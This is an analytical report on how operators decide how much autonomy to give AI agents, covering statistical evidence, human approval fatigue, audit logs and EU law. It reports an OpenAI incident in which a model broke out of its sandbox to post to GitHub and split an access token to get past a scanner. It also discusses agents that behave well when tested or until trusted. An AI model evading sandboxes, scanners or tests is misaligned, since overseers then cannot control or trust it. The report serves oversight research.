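Fraudsters, unlike ordinary customers, choose their requests to find the agent's weak points. An agent might misjudge only 1 in 1,000 ordinary emails and still fall for one particular story every time. A fraudster who discovers that story will use it again, so the next 50 failures are not independent of the first. The clean record still accurately describes past customers, but it puts no bound on the agent's failure rate with this fraudster. Promotion can also attract attackers, because an agent that pays without approval is a more profitable target than one whose refunds a person checks.

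The problem is worse if the software itself is hostile and behaves well until someone trusts it. Call the shop's initial suspicion w, the probability that a skill is waiting for a promotion before it steals. Such a skill produces a clean record with certainty, while an honest skill with error rate p does so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean refunds, the suspicion should be

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ)

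If honest skills make an error in 1 of every 1,000 refunds, an initial suspicion of 1 percent rises to 2.7 percent after 1,000 clean refunds, because an honest skill would more likely than not have made a mistake by then. If honest skills never made mistakes, the suspicion would stay at 1 percent, so clean refunds can't lower it in either case.

Inspection before deployment can help predict later behaviour, because a sound analysis of a skill's scripts covers code that hasn't run yet, including code scheduled to commit a theft next month. It can't provide the same coverage for the skill's written instructions or for the model.

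A package can also turn malicious when someone else takes control of it. Before the 2026 attacks, a company that had installed every earlier release from TanStack and Red Hat without trouble would have had good records for both. Outsiders then planted malicious code in the next releases. Neither developer intended to betray its users, but the effect on anyone who trusted the record was the same as if they had.

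### Agents that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, and this weakens the evidence even if the test cases are realistic in every other way. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests reveal how it behaves at work, so the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the agent recognises 90 percent of 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. The tester usually doesn't know what share the agent recognises. A model may mention in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may also notice one without mentioning it.

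A work record avoids part of this problem, because the customers and the money are real. But an agent may also tell whether a person will check its refunds. If it is more careful when someone checks, its supervised record will overstate how well it works alone. The shop can reduce this effect by paying most refunds without prior approval, keeping the amounts small, and choosing which ones to audit only after the agent has acted.

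### Evidence from OpenAI's models

Two accounts from OpenAI in 2026 show how developers use both kinds of evidence. In the first, which concerns tests, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The evaluation included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

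Tasks taken from real use should resemble later work more closely than invented ones, and 54,000 is a large sample. But even if the model had never left its scope, the rule of three would put the upper bound on how often it does so at about 1 in 18,000, and only for tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff. A model can also do better than another and still have too high an error rate for a particular job, so the shop would still have to test it on refunds.

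The second account, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes failures that tests had missed. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the instructions for the public project it was working on were to post results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

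In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the code contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them at runtime, and openly described this as a way around the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations suited models that worked for shorter periods. A model that gives up after ten minutes never reaches the behaviour that appears after an hour, so more tests of the same length would not have revealed the problem. Each step in the second task could also look acceptable by itself, and a log of 500 acceptable steps may belong to one unacceptable session. An operator should therefore count each session of a long-running agent as one trial, which makes the sample much smaller than the number of logged actions.

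OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed command timed out, but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop.

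OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The report is a developer's account of its own model and doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate a bound on the rate of serious circumvention. A replay also doesn't always lead the model to attempt the same action again.

The case supports using evidence from real work, because limited use revealed failures that the tests had not anticipated. It gives less support to promoting an agent while it runs, because OpenAI withdrew access after the failures and restored it only after changing the model and testing the new safeguards. This is close to what Metere would require of a changed skill.

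Because the failures were found at work, OpenAI also could not prevent all of their effects. It quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A shop that followed OpenAI's example would turn each wrong refund into a new test, but only after paying the first refund of each kind.

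## How often a person can be asked to approve

A record of supervised work is only as reliable as the supervision, and every approach described so far relies on a person's attention at some point. Metere expects busy operators to approve requests without properly checking them if the gate requires approval for every irreversible action. Weber and Taneja still require a person to authorise promotion, because they believe responsible delegation needs a record of who authorised what.

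Both claims could be true, because Metere is writing about hundreds of approvals a day, while Weber and Taneja are writing about an occasional promotion. But the evidence for the promotion comes from the daily approvals. If employees approve refunds without reading them, the owner who later authorises the promotion has very little evidence to judge by, however carefully she decides.

### What users of a coding agent approve

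Most of the usage data comes from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code by default asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Neither article gives the number of users or requests behind its figure. The second article also reports that 62 percent of users had at some time turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals turned off.

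In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets these differences as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

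Interrupting an agent works well in programming, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But if an employee interrupts the refund agent after the bank has paid, it is too late to stop the payment.

In the study's sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents running on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would need eight approvals, which an attentive person could manage. The refund agent takes 240 irreversible actions a day, so Metere's prediction fits the shop much better than it fits the average agent in the sample. The 0.8 percent figure is rough because Claude made the classifications and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. It might be higher under Metere's definition, which includes every change that the runtime can't undo on its own.

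### Careless reviewers and well-behaved agents

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since most requests may deserve approval. Let b be the share of requests that a careful person would reject, and c the share of those bad requests that the actual reviewer rejects. If the reviewer never rejects a good request, then

rejection rate = b × c

A rejection rate of 3 percent could mean that an agent makes bad requests 3 percent of the time and the reviewer catches them all, or that it makes bad requests 22 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of them. Recording more approvals and rejections wouldn't show which is true, because the rejection rate gives only the product of the two numbers.

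The 13.6 percent comes from an experiment in which Anthropic knew which requests were dangerous. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a model that screens commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

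These testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her own files may review requests more carefully. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes didn't change, but testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic was also making the classifier the default reviewer on several subscription plans, a decision the results supported.

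People also approve bad requests when they have been asked only a few times. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40.3 percent of those that went beyond the task. Nearly nine in ten allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which they may have welcomed. But more than a third let the assistant read private messages, and as many let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals, since there were only 18 requests.

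Besides rechecking a random sample of refunds, a shop can look for other signs of careless review. A careful reviewer should reject risky requests more often than routine ones, so one who rejects both at the same low rate may not be reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6 percent said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain privileges, but only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully. One in five said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the last figure is too low because people were reporting on themselves.

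Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. The evidence is weak, though, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

### Fatigue and complacency

Reviewers can become fatigued from answering too many requests, or complacent, paying too little attention to a system because it usually works. In a 2010 review of automation research, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that complacency arises when other tasks compete for an operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it. An employee who approves refunds between phone calls works under these conditions. A better agent can make her complacency worse, because after 500 good refunds in a row she expects the next one to be good.

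Phone users showed a similar lack of attention long before agents existed. Early versions of Android, Google's phone operating system, showed users a list of everything an app wanted to access before they installed it. Users had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users paid attention to these screens or understood them, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recounts. From Android 6.0, released in 2015, newer apps had to ask for sensitive permissions while running, and users could refuse one and keep the app. A request to use the camera is easier to judge just after the user has pressed a button to take a picture.

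Coding agents also ask for approval while running, but far more often than a phone app, which needs only a few permissions and usually keeps them once the user agrees. Their requests can also be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but runs a set-up script, whatever that script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 of these, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. "Pay Anna 40 euros" also gives too little information unless the carrier's record comes with it.

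A hostile email can persuade a reviewer as well as an agent. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that untrusted content can influence which permissions an agent asks a person to grant.

### Asking less often

If a reviewer's attention is limited, a system that asks for approval of every action may be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. A program scored each action for risk and referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of requests, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent.

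When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests, referring every action let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while referring only the riskiest 64 percent of actions let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. When the system referred most routine actions, a malicious request that followed 50 routine ones got through 40 percent of the time.

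Turan stresses that these results follow from the assumed decline, not from measurements of people. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is especially generous, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session. If people miss most bad requests even at the start, sending them fewer requests can help only a little.

Another part of Yan's experiment casts doubt on whether fewer requests are enough. A group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the excess actions, compared with about 60 percent for the people who decided on everything. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random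 assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

Anthropic has the classifier review most commands and involves the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on critical systems.

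### When an inattentive reviewer promotes an agent

Inattention is particularly harmful when an agent's promotion depends on its correction rate. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, a refund agent became eligible for promotion after people corrected 24, 18, 9 and 6 of its drafts in successive windows of 200. Those figures looked like learning, but they also fit an agent that never improved:

| Window | Errors in 200 drafts | Share the reviewer caught | Corrections | Correction rate |
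|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 100% | 24 | 12% |
| 2 | 24 | 75% | 18 | 9% |
| 3 | 24 | 37.5% | 9 | 4.5% |
| 4 | 24 | 25% | 6 | 3% |

As the reviewer's attention fades, the correction rate falls, which satisfies both the requirement for improvement and the 4 percent limit. The owner must still authorise the promotion, but her authorisation adds little protection if she checks only the correction rate.

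The Cloud Security Alliance's requirement of 95 percent accuracy has the same weakness, because it measures accuracy by how many recommendations people accept. An agent with a 97 percent acceptance rate would pass, but if its reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, 22 percent of its recommendations could be bad.

### Planting known errors

Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which the operator plants known errors among the agent's real work and counts how many the reviewer catches. The shop could write 20 bad refund drafts, such as one for a parcel that the carrier has recorded as delivered, and mix them with 200 real ones. A reviewer who catches 12 of the 20 has a catch rate of 60 percent and misses about 40 percent. If she catches the agent's own errors at the same rate, and corrected 6 of its 200 drafts, then

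estimated error rate = correction rate / catch rate = 3% / 0.6 = 5%

The agent is now over the 4 percent limit and stays at its current level. If the reviewer had caught only 5 of the 20, the estimate would have been 12 percent, which is the agent's true error rate in the table.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36 to 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The agent's error rate could then be anywhere from 3.7 to 8.3 percent, so the agent might still qualify. If the reviewer caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the range for the agent's error rate would narrow to about 4.5 to 5.7 percent. Both error-rate ranges exclude the uncertainty from having only six real corrections. Planting 200 errors in one window would double the reviewer's work, and spreading them over ten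 windows would hide a recent drop in the reviewer's attention.

The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as the agent's own. A reviewer will notice a refund of 4,000 euros for a pair of socks more easily than a plausible story about a lost parcel, so obvious plants inflate her catch rate and make the agent look better than it is. The agent's earlier mistakes are a good source of realistic errors. The shop must exclude the planted drafts from the agent's correction rate and ensure the runtime never pays one, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also read more carefully because they expect to find them.

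Metere's DECLARED level depends on signers reading the skills they sign, and companies that verify skills in advance could use the same check on those signers. Now and then, a company could send a signer a skill for handling returns that includes an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, and see whether she signs it.

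## Who answers when a trust level was wrong

Even with careful checks, an agent will sometimes get more freedom than it should have, and someone other than the agent has to answer for the result. Shajari points out that companies can give employees wide discretion partly because employees have careers and reputations to protect and legal duties to meet, and agents have none of these. An investigator therefore has to find the person who gave the agent its freedom, and the records to search depend on how the trust level was set.

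### One batch of refunds, three arrangements

Suppose that one Tuesday a fraudster sends the shop 30 emails about lost parcels, using 30 customer accounts. The agent believes them all and pays 90 euros on each, or 2,700 euros in total, although the carrier had recorded every parcel as delivered. The owner wants to know who let the agent pay without approval, on what evidence and when. The answer depends on whether the agent was running a frozen, verified skill, had been promoted on its record, or received authority for each refund separately. A promotion can leave two kinds of record, so the table has four rows:

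| Record | Who decided | On what evidence | When | Where the trail breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer's attestation (frozen skill) | The holder of a signing key | Only the level, not the evidence for it | A version number, with no date required | It covers what the skill may do, not how well the agent judges claims |
| Sign-off (promotion) | The named owners and the security team | Accuracy, security tests and incidents | At the promotion | The accuracy figure depends on reviewers who may not have read the drafts |
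| Version-controlled trust field (promotion) | The author of the change | Only what the author chose to add | At the change | Without signatures, someone else may have used the author's name |
| Authority lineage (authority per action) | A policy, under a ceiling that a person set | Whatever counted at that moment | At every change and every action | A rule that nobody wrote leaves no entry |

When a frozen skill is at DECLARED, investigators start from the log. Metere's runtime uses a shared request number to link the request, decision and outcome of each irreversible action, and the recorded decision includes the broker's name. The log would show that the broker automatically approved all 30 refunds because the payment was on the manifest's list. Investigators can then trace the manifest to a key, and the key to the signer.

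The signer has a good defence. She attested that the skill's effects would stay within its list, and 30 refunds of 90 euros are within it, but nobody attested that the agent could tell a lost parcel from a delivered one. The operator accepted that risk by loading the skill at a level that needs no approval for refunds, but none of the manifest's five mandatory fields is for the operator's reason.

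If the shop had promoted the agent to Senior under the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, it would know which technical owner, business owner and security team approved the step. The Cloud Security Alliance also requires documented ownership of each agent and a log that links every action to an agent and a session. But its description of the framework doesn't specify what each approver vouches for. The security team may have read the penetration test and the business owner the return-on-investment calculation, while each assumed someone else had checked the refunds. They all relied on an accuracy figure that came from employees clicking "approve" weeks earlier.

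Larsen and Moghaddam's design would make the promotion easier to trace because it stores the trust level as a line in a version-controlled file. Each change is a commit, which records the author, the time, and the old and new values in the file's history. Anyone can compare the versions and reverse the change. But even with the signed changes and protected branches they call for, the history won't show why the level went from "assist" to "autonomous-sampled" unless whoever makes the change writes down the reason. Their design also requires approval for refunds above a threshold at every trust level, but a fraudster who asks for 90 euros at a time would stay below most thresholds.

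Shajari's ACCA, which recalculates an agent's authority as conditions change, would keep the most detailed record. Its log is meant to connect each action to the evidence that counted at the time, the policy that applied, the agent's authority, any human approvals and overrides, and the outcome. An investigator could follow this authority lineage from any of the 30 refunds back to the person who set the limit for each refund. She might find nothing wrong with any individual refund, because each was below that limit. The mistake was that nobody had limited the daily total, and the log would have no entry for that omission.

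The lineage is also only a design so far. Shajari writes that his prototype doesn't connect records across outside identity, monitoring and payment systems, and that he hasn't tested whether an independent investigator could reconstruct an incident from those records. He leaves complete models of organisational and legal accountability to future work.

The shop could fill the largest gap in the promotion records with little extra work. When an employee checks 200 refunds against the carrier's data before a promotion, she can save the list of refunds, the sources she compared and the mistakes she found. The owner can then commit that file with the new trust level and a sentence explaining the decision, so that an investigator could repeat the check after the fraud.

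### What a hash-chained log protects

All these records are useful only if nobody has altered them since. Metere's guidelines require a hash-chained log, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the hash of that entry is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here are the three entries for one of the fraudulent refunds, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

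| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 17: pay Ben 90 euros, parcel lost | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Request 17: approved automatically, on the manifest's list | 7c1e | a930 |
| 3 | Request 17: payment executed | a930 | 4fd2 |

Suppose a manager later changes entry 2 to "approved by Maria". This changes the hash of entry 2 from a930 to, say, d815, but entry 3 still contains a930, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will notice. To hide the change, the manager must also rewrite entry 3, which changes the final hash from 4fd2.

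The manager's change will go undetected if nobody has kept a copy of the old final hash. He controls the whole log, so he can recompute every entry after the change and produce a chain that passes every check. He can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. Metere's threat model excludes an attacker who controls the whole log, but a shop that wants protection from one could send the latest hash to its accountant every evening. The manager could then rewrite only the entries made since the last message undetected.

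The chain's hashes protect false entries as well as true ones. The agent believed a fraudster's email, so entry 1 wrongly records Ben's parcel as lost. The chain also can't reveal a payment that never entered the log, so Metere compares the log with what changed in the world.

The chain also can't show whether a person read what she approved. If Maria had approved the refund herself, entry 2 would contain her name and her answer. The shop could also log how long the request was on her screen and whether she opened the carrier's record. An approval after one second would be good evidence that she didn't check, but a two-minute delay would be weak evidence that she did, since she may have been on the phone.

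A log that nobody can change also conflicts with privacy law, because it contains customers' names and complaints. Larsen and Moghaddam identify this problem in their own design, where customers have a right to deletion but audits depend on the signed history. They suggest encrypting each record with its own key and destroying the key when the customer's data must be deleted. If the hashes cover the encrypted text, the chain remains valid, but nobody can read that entry again, so the shop would lose part of its evidence.

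### The same condition, different authority

Some rules for setting trust are hard to defend even with a complete log, because an agent's level depends on its history as well as its present condition. This is called path dependence. One such rule, TRAP, lowers an agent's level only after a sharp drop in its readiness score. It carries the level and a counter from one interval to the next, so two agents with identical readings can have different authority.

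Shihab and colleagues measure it with a Path-Dependence Index, which comes from an earlier study of the same rule. Take a condition x, meaning particular values for trust, stability and risk. Consider every possible history h that ends in that condition, and let λ(h) be the level the agent then holds. The index is

PDI(x) = max λ(h) − min λ(h)

An index of 0 means the condition determines the level, and an index of 3 means one agent may be three levels above another with the same readings.

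The researchers chose 50 conditions with readiness scores from 0.484 to 0.548. For each condition, a program built histories that brought the agent there with different levels, without letting trust or stability change faster than they normally do in the simulator. The index was 3 at all 50 conditions. In one, trust was 0.68, stability 0.76 and risk 0.16, for a readiness score of 0.536, and one agent held level 0 while another held level 3.

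The true spread could be larger, because the program failed in all 100 attempts to construct a history that arrived with level 4, although the researchers know such histories exist. But the program looked for extreme histories, so the index doesn't measure how far apart two ordinary agents would be. In 4,000 ordinary simulated runs, 46 to 69 percent of recurring conditions appeared at two or more levels, depending on how finely the researchers divided the readings. Part of that comes from agents keeping their level for a while within one run. As in the other TRAP experiments, the readings were synthetic.

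Shihab and colleagues attribute the spread to TRAP keeping an agent's level when nothing drops sharply, and they warn that such differences may not fade. Under the rule as they define it, the differences would shrink but not disappear. A score of 0.536 is high enough to promote an agent from level 0 or level 1. If conditions stayed the same, the lower agent would reach level 2 within six intervals. It would stay there because promotion to level 3 requires a score of 0.55, while the other agent would keep level 3 indefinitely.

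Suppose the shop runs two copies of its refund agent under TRAP and lets agents at level 3 or above pay refunds without approval. The copy at level 3 pays the 30 fraudulent refunds. The owner asks why it was allowed to pay alone when the other copy, with the same readings that morning, needed approval for everything. The current readings don't explain the difference, so she needs every score, level and counter value since the two histories diverged, perhaps weeks ago. She may then learn that a few brief jumps in risk kept resetting one copy's counter, a cause that has little to do with refunds.

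It can be reasonable to base an agent's trust level on its history. A shop owner who trusts an agent more than a new one after a good quarter can give that quarter's refunds as her reason. TRAP is harder to justify because the part of the history that decides the level may not be a reason to trust the agent. Shajari also allows rules that depend on history, for example to stop authority from switching back and forth, but he requires the system to keep the relevant history where the agent can't alter it.

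### Before and after marketing under the EU AI Act

European law also distinguishes checks before use from changes afterwards. Most of the duties in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for recruitment, exam grading and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. A refund agent isn't on that list, but if the same shop used an agent to assess customers' credit before letting them pay in instalments, that agent would normally be high-risk.

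Before such a system goes on the market or into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, logging and human oversight. For creditworthiness systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself and signs a declaration. As with Metere's DECLARED level, a responsible party vouches for the system in advance. However, the provider's declaration covers much more than a list of permitted effects, and the provider is legally responsible for it.

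The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release, which is called post-market monitoring. The system must record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use the system, called deployers, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a dispute over a promotion. If the shop promotes its credit agent in January and a customer complains in September, the logs of the work that justified the promotion may already be gone. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but that wouldn't necessarily include the shop's reasons for the promotion.

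None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's dates from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The definition doesn't mention privileges or trust levels, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that the Act doesn't explicitly address agents. Still, the wording suggests that some increases in an agent's trust level would count as substantial modifications and others wouldn't.

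Suppose the provider assessed the credit agent on the basis that an employee approves every decision, and the shop later lets the agent decide alone. The provider didn't plan this change, which removes the human oversight the assessment relied on. It therefore looks like a substantial modification, even though the code is unchanged. The shop might then have to take over the provider's duties, because the Act treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

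If the provider had instead assessed the agent at every trust level and documented the conditions for moving between them, a promotion under those conditions would be a planned change and probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The Act explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider determined those changes in advance. A ceiling like Shajari's would fit the definition well, because authority could rise and fall below a ceiling the provider had assessed, but raising the ceiling would need a new assessment.

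Metere's rule against promotion during a session makes no difference here. The Act measures time from the system's release, not from the start of a session, so a promotion at the nightly restart is a later change, just as one during a session would be. All of this is an interpretation of the text, which no court has yet applied to an agent's promotion.

### Software that changes after sale

The AI Act sets duties, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, determines who compensates people harmed by a defective product. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive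 (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules.

The shop couldn't use the directive to recover its 2,700 euros. As the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises it, the directive concerns damage to natural persons and covers death and injury, damage to property that people don't use only for work, and the loss of private data. The shop's loss is purely financial, so it would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier to get the money back.

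An agent for private users is a better test case. Suppose a company sells an agent that tidies files on home computers and asks before deleting anything. A year later, the company remotely raises the agent's trust level so that it can delete files without asking, and the agent deletes a family's only copies of their photographs.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as that was within the manufacturer's control. The company raised the level itself, so it would struggle to argue that the agent was safe on the day of the sale.

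Product safety law is the first test of whether the increase is a substantial modification. Where that law sets no threshold, the increase counts under the directive if it changed the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also created a new hazard or increased the risk. Deleting without asking clearly increases the risk. If the company had foreseen the promotion, the increase might not count as a substantial modification, but the company wouldn't escape responsibility, because the promotion would then be part of the product it sold. Under the directive, courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn or gain new features after its release.

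The classification matters more when someone other than the manufacturer raises the trust level. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. A computer dealer who unlocked unsupervised deletion before reselling the agent could therefore have to pay for the deleted photographs.

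DataGuidance explains that a product counts as newly placed on the market or put into service if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. An agent sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new directive if its maker substantially modified it in 2027. No court has decided whether raising an agent's trust level, which may only involve changing a setting, counts as a substantial modification.

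The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records of trust decisions. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. Suppose the file-tidying agent got its level from a rule like TRAP, and the company kept only the latest readings. The company couldn't show why the agent had permission to delete the photographs. If the court had ordered it to disclose the history behind that permission, the family might no longer need to prove the defect.
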